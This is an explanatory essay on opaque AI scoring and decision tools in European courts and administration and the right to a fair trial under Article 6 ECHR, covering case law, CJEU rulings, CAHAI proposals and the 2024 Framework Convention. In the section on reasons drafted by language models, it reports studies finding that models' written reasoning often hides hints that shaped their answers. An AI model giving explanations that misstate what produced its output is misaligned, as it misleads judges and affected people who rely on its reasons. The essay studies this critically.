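# Opaque AI in courts and public administration and the right to a fair trial

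## What a fair trial requires and what makes an AI system opaque

Public authorities and courts use AI systems in decisions about welfare, housing, policing and sentencing. Some of these systems produce results that nobody involved can explain, which can conflict with European human rights law, under which people are entitled to a fair hearing and a decision with reasons. In a hypothetical case, a city suspends every housing benefit claim that a fraud-detection system scores above 70 out of 100, and a woman loses her benefit because she scored 82. She asks why she got that score, but the official who signed the suspension letter does not know. She goes to court, and the judge, who has the letter and the score, cannot find out either.

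She would rely on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The Council's court, the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), hears complaints against states, normally from people who have already tried their national courts. Both bodies are separate from the European Union, which has 27 members, its own legislation and its own court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg. Every EU state is also a party to the Convention, so both systems often apply to the same dispute. The CJEU interprets EU law, and the ECtHR is the final authority on Article 6.

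### The guarantees in Article 6

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies when a court determines a criminal charge or someone's "civil rights and obligations". It guarantees "a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time" before an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) collects the case law on how the article applies in civil cases. The Court's Registry prepares the guide, which does not bind the judges.

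A tribunal must be independent of the government, parliament and the parties, and it must decide cases itself. In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, needed to know whether a treaty applied. Following its usual practice, it asked the minister and treated the answer as binding, and the applicant had no chance to contest it. The ECtHR held that a court that does this lacks full jurisdiction. A judge who treated the 82 as settled would have much the same problem.

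Adversarial proceedings require that each party can see and comment on everything submitted to the court to influence its decision. It hardly matters whether the material swayed the judge, as the ECtHR held in *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997). The parties decide for themselves what deserves a reply. The closely related principle of equality of arms requires that each party can present its case without a substantial disadvantage against the other. *Hentrich v. France* (1994) comes close to the woman's situation. The authority's reasons were too summary and general for the applicant to mount a reasoned challenge, and the courts then declined to let her submit her own arguments.

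A score is probably most comparable to an expert's report. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), the ECtHR recognised that a medical report in a field outside the judges' knowledge is likely to dominate their view of the facts, so the parties must be able to comment on it effectively. In *Cangı and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), it found a violation because the applicants could not examine the material behind the main experts' conclusions. The ECtHR considers whether the parties could participate properly in the proceedings as a whole, and it does not recognise a blanket right to every document an expert consults.

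### How much a court must explain

The ECtHR derives the duty to give reasons from the idea of a fair hearing, although the text of Article 6 § 1 does not mention reasons. A reasoned decision shows the parties that the court has heard them, and it lets the losing party use any right of appeal.

The standard test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994). A landlord sought to evict the tenant of a bar in Madrid because a third party's gaming machines stood on the premises, which the landlord treated as an unauthorised sublet. The tenant argued, among other things, that the landlord had sued after the fifteen-year time limit. The tenant won at first instance on another ground, but the appeal court reversed that judgment and allowed the eviction without addressing the time limit. The Spanish government maintained that this silence amounted to an implied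 rejection of the tenant's argument.

The ECtHR disagreed by eight votes to one. The tenant had made the argument clearly and offered evidence for it, and the landlord had to lose if it was right, so the argument needed "a specific and express reply". Without one, nobody could tell whether the appeal court had rejected the argument or overlooked it. The ECtHR did not consider whether the tenant was right about the time limit, and it refused him compensation for his financial loss because it could not guess how a properly reasoned appeal would have ended. Judge Bernhardt, who dissented, would have intervened only where national judges had more or less obviously ignored an essential argument.

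The duty to give reasons is limited in other respects. In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), the Grand Chamber, the most senior formation of the European Court of Human Rights, confirmed that courts need not answer every argument in detail and that an appeal court may in principle adopt the lower court's reasons. *Helle v. Finland* (1997) adds that a court giving sparse reasons must still have addressed the essential issues itself. A short and even rather formulaic judgment can therefore be sufficient if it addresses the point that decides the case.

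A decision without reasons can sometimes satisfy the right to a fair trial. In 2004 a Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet, a former political aide, of the murder of the politician André Cools, and he was sentenced to 20 years. The jury answered yes to four questions about him and explained none of its answers, as Belgian law allowed. The European Court of Human Rights recorded that the foreman of a Belgian jury read out an instruction telling jurors that they did not have to explain how they became convinced. They only had to ask themselves whether they were "inwardly convinced".

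The Grand Chamber ruled for Taxquet on narrow grounds in November 2010. The judgment repeated the orthodox position, described in an article abstract on the ECHR Blog (2011), that a traditional jury's unreasoned verdict is in principle compatible with Article 6. However, the proceedings must contain enough safeguards for the accused and the public to understand the verdict, a principle that Hemptinne (2011) quotes in an account of the Belgian jury. Precise questions to the jurors, read with the indictment, can make a verdict understandable, but those in Taxquet's case did not. According to the headnote of the European Court of Human Rights' *Taxquet c. Belgique* (2010), the questions were neither precise nor specific to him, although several people stood accused, and the answers left him unable to tell which evidence had persuaded the jury.

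Belgium had already changed its law by then, and its assize courts have had to state their main reasons since January 2010. The European Court of Human Rights has not made that a general rule. A concurring opinion in Taxquet's case warned that compulsory reasons would undermine the jury system and intrude on each state's choice of criminal procedure. The judges later disagreed about how to apply the test in *Lhermitte v. Belgium*, where dissenters thought the lack of reasons on the applicant's guilt and criminal responsibility made the trial unfair.

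Taxquet's case is useful to anyone defending an opaque AI system, because it shows that a decision-maker who gives no reasons does not automatically breach Article 6. But the case concerned a jury, and juries have deep constitutional roots in the states that use them. It is far from obvious that a scoring tool bought from a supplier deserves the same deference. Even a jury needs safeguards that make its verdict intelligible.

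### When Article 6 reaches a public authority

These cases help the woman with the housing benefit only if Article 6 covers her dispute, which it very probably does. Article 6 applies to a genuine and serious dispute over a civil right that national law at least arguably recognises, provided the proceedings are directly decisive for that right. "Civil" has its own meaning under the Convention, so a state cannot avoid Article 6 by classifying the matter as public law. The ECtHR has applied Article 6 to social security since *Feldbrugge v. the Netherlands* (1986), to benefits that do not depend on contributions since *Salesi v. Italy* (1993), and to housing assistance in *Fazia Ali v. the United Kingdom* (2015). In *Pocius v. Lithuania* (2010), it applied Article 6 to a man's attempt to remove his name from a police database that listed him as a potential danger to society, because the listing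 affected his reputation, private life and job prospects.

Two large areas of administration fall mostly outside the civil limb of Article 6. In *Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001), the ECtHR excluded tax disputes as part of the "hard core of public-authority prerogatives". In *Maaouia v. France* (2000), it excluded decisions on the entry, residence and removal of foreigners. A system that scores visa applicants or picks tax returns for audit may therefore be as opaque as the one in the invented case without raising an issue under the civil limb.

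These boundaries have exceptions. An asylum claim is not a civil matter, but an asylum-seeker's claim to emergency accommodation is, as the ECtHR held in *M.K. and Others v. France* (2022). Tax penalties can fall under the criminal limb. *Case of Melgarejo Martinez de Abellanosa v. Spain* (2021) concerned a surcharge for late payment of a tax debt that the Spanish courts had declared void. The taxpayer argued that the surcharge should be void too. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Lack of reasoning of a tax court regarding the basic claim*, the ECtHR found it impossible to tell whether the national court had examined that argument. The Madrid eviction case had involved the same fault 27 years earlier.

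Where Article 6 does apply, an authority such as a benefits office need not be independent or hold public hearings if a court with full jurisdiction can review its decision afterwards. According to the guide published by the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), that court must be able to examine the questions of fact and law that matter to the dispute, answer the claimant's grounds point by point, and quash the decision if the claimant is right. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), another housing benefit case, the ECtHR found a violation because the reviewing court could not decide the central issue.

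The standard is less strict in specialised fields such as town planning, where a court may leave the authority's judgment in place unless it rests on a perverse or irrational reading of the facts. The ECtHR considers the subject of the decision, the safeguards in the authority's own procedure and what the claimant disputes. A plain question of fact calls for closer scrutiny than a technical one, so the level of scrutiny could depend on which kind of question a risk score raises. The city would presumably call it technical, while the woman would answer that the dispute is about a plain fact, whether she lives where she says she does.

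Some decisions never reach a judge. In *Fišić v. Croatia*, an October 2026 judgment listed on the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 Civil* (2026) page, a bidder for a lease of municipal property could not obtain judicial review of a mayor's decision.

Article 13 of the Convention adds a right to an effective remedy before a national authority for anyone with an arguable complaint that the state has violated a Convention right. The complaint need not concern Article 6, so a person facing deportation can invoke Article 13 together with, for example, the right to family life.

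### Where opacity comes from

An AI system is opaque when the people who use it, review it or are affected by it cannot find out how it reached its output. Sometimes its developers cannot either, as the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) observed in its *Feasibility Study* (2020), which examined whether the organisation needed a legal framework for AI. CAHAI used "AI system" broadly, to cover both simple rule-based programs and machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data. Systems this varied can be opaque for different reasons. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016): secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself.

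Suppose the city's system is only a table of points. A recent change of address adds 30, irregular income 25 and a gap in the paperwork 27, which makes 82. Anyone with the table could check the sum, but the city or the company that sold it refuses to release it. Disclosure would completely remove this kind of opacity. If publication would help fraudsters, the city can show the table in confidence to the court and the claimant, or to an independent auditor. If only the auditor sees it, however, the claimant still cannot argue her own case, even with the auditor's assurance. Article 6 gives no absolute right to see evidence. In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), the ECtHR accepted that a state may withhold some material if the very essence of the party's rights survives and the procedure compensates for the disadvantage. That case concerned classified information, and a supplier's commercial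 interest looks like a weaker ground for secrecy.

Suppose the city hands over everything, in the form of several thousand lines of code and a statistical report. Neither the woman, her lawyer nor the judge can read them. She needs an expert witness who can, or officials and judges with enough training to follow one. Plain documentation would also help. All this costs money, which again raises the issue of equality of arms. In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the ECtHR found a breach where the state had refused legal aid to defendants facing a far wealthier opponent.

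Complexity is harder to deal with. A model trained on past cases may contain thousands or billions of numerical weights, which the training process adjusts little by little to reduce the model's errors. A change of address is then not worth a fixed number of points. Its effect depends on the woman's age, her rent, the month in which she applied and everything else in the file. Burrell's example is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task into parts that make sense to people. An expert with full access to the model could recompute the woman's score of 82 exactly and still be unable to give her a reason for it.

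Neither disclosure nor training solves this problem. The city could switch to a simpler model, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. It could use a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a score, though these estimates are approximations and can be wrong about what the model did. It could also keep such models out of decisions of this kind, an option Burrell raises too. The causes of opacity can overlap, and while a system stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is a model too complex to understand or a simple table with three rows.

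A general account of how a system works is also different from an explanation of one output. The general account covers the system's purpose, the data behind it, the factors it uses, the threshold and the error rate. With it, the woman could argue that the system is unreliable or that the city should not use it, but she still would not know why she scored 82. She also needs to know which facts about her raised the score, and whether correcting one of them would have brought it below 70. From the table of points she can see that if the change of address is a clerical mistake, her score drops to 52 and the benefit continues. Taxquet had a detailed general account of the jury, because the Belgian code of criminal procedure laid out how jurors receive their questions, deliberate and vote. The Grand Chamber ruled in his favour because he could not learn what had led the jurors to convict him.

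## How opacity interferes with reasons, challenge and review

The Council of Europe's CAHAI warned in its feasibility study that opacity can make it impossible to understand the reasoning behind a system's output, which makes it hard for people to challenge the decision or obtain a remedy. The argument comes down to four problems: a decision may lack usable reasons, the person affected may be unable to contest it, a court may be unable to review it, and the official meant to check the system's output may simply accept it.

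CAHAI had no ECtHR judgment on AI and knew of no pending case. In January 2025 Judge Saadet Yüksel told a seminar of senior European judges that this had not changed, according to the ECtHR's proceedings, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ECtHR had dealt with facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), but under Article 8, the right to private life. On the ECtHR's *Article 6 Criminal* page, none of the summaries of the 50 latest cases, up to November 2026, mentions AI. The same is true of its page for civil cases, where the nearest entry concerns a teacher who lost his job because his name was on a list of users of a messaging app. Both pages are selections, so a less prominent judgment may exist. Most of the rulings below come from other courts or rest on other rights, so they are only indirect evidence of what Article 6 requires.

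### Outputs that nobody can explain

A judge could write that the woman with the housing benefit lost because she scored 82. But if she had argued that the score was wrong, Article 6 would require a specific reply to that argument, and citing the score would not be one.

The CJEU has gone furthest in defining a proper explanation. Its case concerned an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of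 her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that neither the algorithm nor a description of every step is a sufficient explanation. If a credit reference agency believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot contain a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

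This right comes from EU data protection law, and the customer was using it against a private company. Its purpose is still close to that of a reasoned decision, because the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. In 2020 CAHAI described the existence of a right to explanation under the GDPR as highly contested, but the CJEU has since confirmed that the right exists for automated decisions of this kind.

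It is less clear how much the ruling helps when the model is too complex to understand. The city could run the woman's file through the model again with a different address and report truthfully that her score drops below 70. She still would not know why her address counted against her, or whether it was a sensible ground for suspecting fraud. A court needs to know that before it can uphold the suspension.

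### Reasons written by a language model

CAHAI wrote before courts began to use chatbots, which produce reasons on request. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public inventory of digital tools in the justice system. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) lists 176 of them, including 51 added in 2025. Of the new tools, 33 offer decision support, often through language models that help with research and drafting. A Bulgarian tool drafts judicial acts from earlier case law. CEPEJ had no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision, but it found that countries do not systematically collect data on the effects of these tools.

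Discipline has so far concerned confidentiality, not opacity. According to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), Spain's judicial council fined a provincial judge €1,000 over a ruling that contained text from ChatGPT. The offence was disclosing case information through an unauthorised channel, not using AI as such.

Vytautas Mizaras, a judge of Lithuania's Constitutional Court, argued at the European Court of Human Rights seminar that AI systems cannot yet give meaningful explanations for their decisions. Language models do give explanations, but it is hard to know whether these match what produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. In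 cases where the hint changed the answer, and so had evidently influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested for the same fault without planting hints. It asked models whether X was greater than Y and then whether Y was greater than X, and counted how often they gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The problem therefore seems much smaller without a hint, but a judge who asks for a draft dismissing an appeal gives the model a very strong one. Neither experiment involved court judgments, and newer models have replaced all those tested.

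Defenders of these tools can reply that people also give explanations that don't reflect how they decided. In an experiment described by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody spontaneously mentioned the position. A judge may likewise reach a conclusion by instinct and find the grounds afterwards. On this view, the law requires a justification that others can test, and the thought process behind the decision is irrelevant.

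I think much of that reply is right, at least for questions of law, because an appeal court can assess a legal argument whoever wrote it.

However, the ECtHR does consider who wrote the reasons. In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), it found a violation of Article 6 because judges who had taken no part in the trial wrote the reasons for another judge's verdicts. In *Iancu v. Romania* (2021), it accepted a judgment drafted by an assistant judge who had attended the hearings and deliberations. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by the Court's Registry, cites both cases. Both were criminal cases, and the ECtHR has not applied them to software. By analogy, a judge who decides the case and checks an AI-written draft against the file before adopting it probably does not breach Article 6 by doing so, while one who takes both the result and the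 grounds from a chatbot is in a much weaker position.

The reply also does not resolve the problem with the housing benefit score. A score of 82 comes with no justification, so an appeal court has nothing to test.

### Access to the material behind the evidence

The closest fair-trial case that CAHAI could cite was *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019). Prosecutors investigating a failed Icelandic bank had collected an enormous amount of data and used a program called Clearwell to search it for relevant documents. The accused bankers complained that they could neither search the full collection nor influence which documents were selected.

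The ECtHR accepted that prosecutors may sift material on this scale. But it considered letting the defence help set the criteria for relevance an important safeguard, and it thought that refusing further searches of documents the prosecution had already tagged would in principle raise an issue. It still found no violation of Article 6 on this point, because the lack of access had not made the trial unfair overall.

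In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), by contrast, the Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 6. The Turkish courts had convicted the applicant of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, and the decisive evidence was data showing that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. He did not have full and timely access to the data, and according to the European Court of Human Rights paper, the national courts made matters worse by not addressing central points in the case. The Grand Chamber also observed that the technology behind electronic evidence can make it harder for judges to establish whether the evidence is authentic and accurate.

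Both rulings are the most direct authority available because they rest on Article 6, but neither concerned a predictive model. An expert with the raw data can look for evidence that a man used an app, whereas the woman's score of 82 does not record anything she did. To contest it, she would need to know how often the system is wrong about people like her and how the score changes with the inputs. Mizaras argued at the European Court of Human Rights seminar that a party should have access to the algorithm whenever a judge intends to rely on it, so that the party can question its scientific validity and the weight it gives to each factor. Access would remove the secrecy but would not make a complex algorithm easier to understand.

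### Courts that cannot check the system

On review, CAHAI argued that without transparency nobody can establish whether an authority has respected a right such as non-discrimination. The District Court of The Hague faced that difficulty in February 2020, in a case about SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and debts, and flagged people for investigation for possible fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection.

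The court held that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the Convention because it was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the interference with private life. The judges could not check the government's account of how the system worked and counted this against the government. Campaign groups had challenged the legislation as a whole, so the court did not need to find that any particular person had received an unfair decision. Article 8 can therefore apply to a system before any dispute engages Article 6. However, this was a first-instance ruling, and the state did not appeal.

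The CJEU addressed machine learning more directly in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, airlines give national authorities booking data, which the authorities compare with "pre-determined criteria" to identify passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The CJEU held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, and that this could deprive the passenger of the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

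The prohibition depends partly on the wording of one directive. A model frozen after training does not change its own criteria, so an authority could argue that it remains lawful. The concern about remedies would apply equally to a frozen model. Article 47 also covers more than civil rights and criminal charges, so a person may be able to rely on it where EU law governs a tax or immigration decision.

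### Officials who follow the score

Authorities often answer these objections by pointing out that a human takes the final decision, but CAHAI doubted that this gives much protection. The right to avoid an automated decision applies only if the decision was "solely" automated, and CAHAI noted that a cursory check by someone short of time or information could make the right meaningless. It also warned that responsibility becomes harder to trace when many actors are involved in a system.

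In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German bank refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, had given the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. But the bank could not explain the score, and on SCHUFA's argument the agency did not have to. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

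The same reasoning could help the woman whose housing benefit was suspended automatically once she scored above 70. An official's signature would not necessarily make the decision a human one. But this ruling, too, is about data protection, and the GDPR permits some automated decisions, including those that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The ruling also does not bind every member of the Council of Europe.

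The evidence on how people treat a machine's advice is mixed. Veronika Fikfak, a professor of human rights law at University College London, told a drafting group in May 2026 that people supervise AI poorly, tending either to approve its recommendations without thinking or to dismiss ones they should follow. In her talk, included in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), she recommended testing how staff interact with a tool before a court adopts it. She spoke as an outside expert about the ECtHR, which plans a chatbot for its own case law.

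In three Dutch experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But people can defer too much to experts as well, so this does not show that officials examine a score properly. One of the experiments involved 1,345 civil servants and took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms. An authority that relies on human control would do better to show how often its officials overrule the system, and whether they were right to do so.

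### Whether explanations cost accuracy

CAHAI noted that in some situations a system can only be made easier to explain by making it less accurate. If so, a readable model might wrongly suspend more people's benefits than an opaque one. The best-known test case concerns COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, with warnings about their limits, although the tool's maker kept the formula secret.

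Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with untrained people in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online, each of whom read short descriptions of 50 defendants from a set of 1,000 in Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave sex, age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned after each answer whether they were right. On average they were correct 62.1 per cent of the time. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was correct 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for COMPAS.

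Dressel and Farid then built a simple statistical model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was 66.8 per cent accurate on the full set of 7,214 defendants, against 65.4 per cent for COMPAS. A more flexible model did no better. They contrasted their two inputs with the 137 items they attributed to COMPAS, but its developer replied that the risk score used only six.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms beat the participants on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants received no immediate feedback, which is closer to the position of a judge, who may never learn what a defendant did next. In some tests the algorithms approached 90 per cent accuracy, while people reached about 60 per cent.

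These findings are a good reason not to assume that unaided judges predict better than statistical tools. They do not show that the tools have to be opaque, because Lin and colleagues compared algorithms with people. COMPAS was opaque mainly because its owner kept it secret, and a model with two inputs could match it. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2022), by Caroline Wang and colleagues, reports similar results using records from Florida and Kentucky. Their interpretable models performed about as well as the opaque ones and better than COMPAS, although models trained in one state did not transfer well to the other.

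Reoffending is hard to predict from a short record, so a complex model may be little more accurate than a simple one. Complex models often have a large advantage with images or long texts. A benefit file of addresses, dates and income figures looks more like the COMPAS data, but that is a guess until someone tests it. A court that hears the accuracy argument could ask the city to run a readable model on the same past cases and disclose both error rates.

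## From the 2020 proposals to the Framework Convention on AI

In the Council of Europe's feasibility study, CAHAI accepted that existing law applies to AI but objected that rights are worded too broadly for people to know how they apply. Article 6 does not mention algorithms, so one judge may decide that a fair trial includes access to the workings of a scoring system while another decides that it does not. Two people with the same grievance then get different protection. CAHAI suggested giving people an explicit right to examine and contest evidence that comes from an AI system.

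### What CAHAI proposed

Under CAHAI's proposals, the city would have had to tell the woman promptly that an AI system had made or significantly informed the decision to suspend her housing benefit. It would also have had to give her an explanation she could understand, with at least enough detail to let her challenge the decision.

CAHAI accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a system produced a particular output. In those cases it wanted independent auditors to be able to examine the system's algorithm and data, and how its developers had designed, trained and tested it. An audit is a useful fallback, but it protects people differently from an explanation. It might establish that the system wrongly flags one claimant in ten without showing whether a particular claimant is one of them.

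She could also have demanded that a person review the decision. CAHAI wanted that person to be able to overrule the system in practice, with enough time and without automation bias. In a footnote, the feasibility study suggests that, where feasible, the reviewer should not know what the machine decided. The review would then be an independent second opinion, though the city would have to pay for the work twice. The study also warns, in another footnote, against using the human as a "crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

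The most practical proposal, from CAHAI, was that public authorities should not buy AI systems from suppliers that refuse to waive trade secrecy where it prevents a human rights impact assessment or its publication. An authority has the most leverage before it signs the contract. If it doesn't secure the waiver then, the claimant has to challenge the supplier's secrecy in court, probably with less money and time.

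### The CEPEJ charter and the use of AI in court

For courts, CAHAI drew on the European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems, which CEPEJ adopted in December 2018. The charter is not binding. Its five principles are respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and keeping AI under the user's control.

According to the feasibility study, CEPEJ was concerned that tools for predicting judgments could have a "performative effect" and lead judges to delegate responsibility. Suppose a tool predicts that 80 per cent of a judge's colleagues would dismiss an appeal. If she then dismisses it, her ruling becomes further evidence in the next version of the tool that such appeals fail.

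CAHAI took from the charter that AI must not undermine access to a judge, equality of arms, adversarial proceedings or judicial independence. It then set out what the parties might need to see when a court has used AI to support its decision:

- the training and testing data
- information on how the court used the system
- an understandable account of how the system reached its recommendation
- details of how people interpreted the output and acted on it

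The last item might help the woman most if the same rule applied to the city, because it could show whether the official had opened her file before signing the letter. CAHAI also thought that a person suing over an AI system should have access to relevant information held by the defendant or a third party, and should not face a higher standard of proof than other claimants. It called for all these proposals to be fairly balanced against national security and intellectual property.

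### From CAHAI to the treaty

The strongest option would have been a protocol adding AI rights to the European Convention on Human Rights. People could then have relied on those rights before the ECtHR, and recognition would not have depended on a suitable case reaching the court. CAHAI cautioned that a protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, would be poorly suited to detailed requirements, and would send technical disputes to a court that already had too many cases.

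CAHAI favoured a new binding treaty because amending the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108+, would have left out systems that do not process personal data, and voluntary guidelines could not be enforced. Instruments for particular sectors would supplement the new treaty. CAHAI left open whether it should be an ordinary convention, which typically creates specific rights and obligations, or a framework convention, which sets out principles and leaves states to turn them into law. People therefore normally cannot rely on a framework convention in court just because their state has ratified it.

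According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on the session that settled the study's text, the Netherlands, Sweden, Israel and Russia wanted a conclusion that did not favour one type of instrument, while Germany saw a need for a new legal instrument specific to AI. The Netherlands also asked for every new right to be justified and wanted authorities to remain free to automate routine administrative decisions. The chairs reminded everyone that the study was a policy document, not a draft treaty.

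CAHAI adopted a final paper on possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded it in 2022, according to a catalogue entry for the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, told the CAI to write a framework convention "conducive to innovation" with "general common principles", so the stronger form of treaty was already ruled out when drafting began.

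According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the EU took part in the negotiations, and eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined as observers, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry. Many of these states are not bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which probably helps to explain why the text is so general. The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft on 18 December 2023, after the second reading, and this became the basis for the third and final reading. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

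### What the treaty requires of courts and agencies

The Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) applies under Article 3 to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Its explanatory report, though not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, counts municipalities as public authorities and includes companies working for them under contract. The convention therefore covers the city, and also its supplier if the supplier runs the system for the city.

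The treaty might not cover the system itself. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and the explanatory report contrasts this with simpler software that follows rules written solely by people. If officials drew up the table of points that produced the woman's score of 82, the treaty probably does not apply, even though she is just as unable to contest a score based on a secret table. CAHAI's definition would have covered such a system. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies in either case because it concerns the fairness of the proceedings.

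Article 3 also allows states not to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence altogether. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 5 deals most directly with the courts. States must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including "respect for judicial independence and access to justice". The article requires states only to try to prevent such use, and it does not name any use of AI that a court must avoid.

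Article 8 calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The explanatory report concedes that even the people who design or deploy a system often cannot trace the exact path to an output, so transparency becomes "a question of degree". It suggests that an authority could, for instance, list the factors the system considers. The woman could not learn from a list reading "address, income, paperwork" which factor had raised her score. Such a list would also fall short of what the CJEU requires from a credit agency under EU data protection law.

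Under Article 9, states must ensure accountability for harm to human rights. The drafters wanted decisions to be traceable to a specific person or organisation, which would make it harder for the city and its supplier to blame each other.

Article 14, on remedies, would help the woman most. It requires states to ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to affected people. The information must be "sufficient for the affected persons to contest" a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

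This test is demanding because it measures information by what a person can do with it. If the city's file does not let the woman contest her score, she can argue that the file is insufficient, however complex the model is. But the article requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in keeping with the state's own legal system. Each state also decides what "significantly affect" and "substantially informed" mean. A city could hardly deny that the score substantially informed its decision if it suspends every claim above 70, but it might try to deny this if it merely shows the score to an official.

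Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where AI significantly affects human rights, but only in accordance with the international and domestic law that already applies. The explanatory report gives human review by people with the necessary competence, training and authority as an example of such a safeguard, but the treaty itself does not mention it. Article 15 also provides, where appropriate, for telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. This would cover a chatbot on the city's website, but probably not a letter from an official who relied on a score.

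Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The measures must consider how severe and how likely the harm is, continue throughout a system's life and include documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people affected and require testing before first use. The treaty does not prescribe an assessment method, and HUDERIA is one option. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they regard as incompatible with human rights.

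| CAHAI's proposal in 2020 | Framework Convention in 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right to challenge and get insight into AI-based evidence | Information sufficient to contest a decision (Article 14), but no specific rule on evidence | Softened |
| Notice that AI made or informed a decision | Notice when a person interacts with an AI system (Article 15); other information where appropriate (Article 14) | Softened |
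| Right to a meaningful explanation | "Adequate" transparency (Article 8) | Dropped as an individual right |
| Audit where no explanation is possible | Documentation, and testing where appropriate (Articles 14 and 16) | Softened |
| Review by a person able to overrule the system | An example in the explanatory report | Dropped from the treaty text |
| No purchase where a supplier's secrecy blocks assessment | No equivalent rule | Dropped |
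| Effective remedies | Remedies and a way to complain (Article 14), within existing obligations | Kept, with qualifications |
| Systematic risk assessment | Duty on states to provide for it (Article 16) | Kept |

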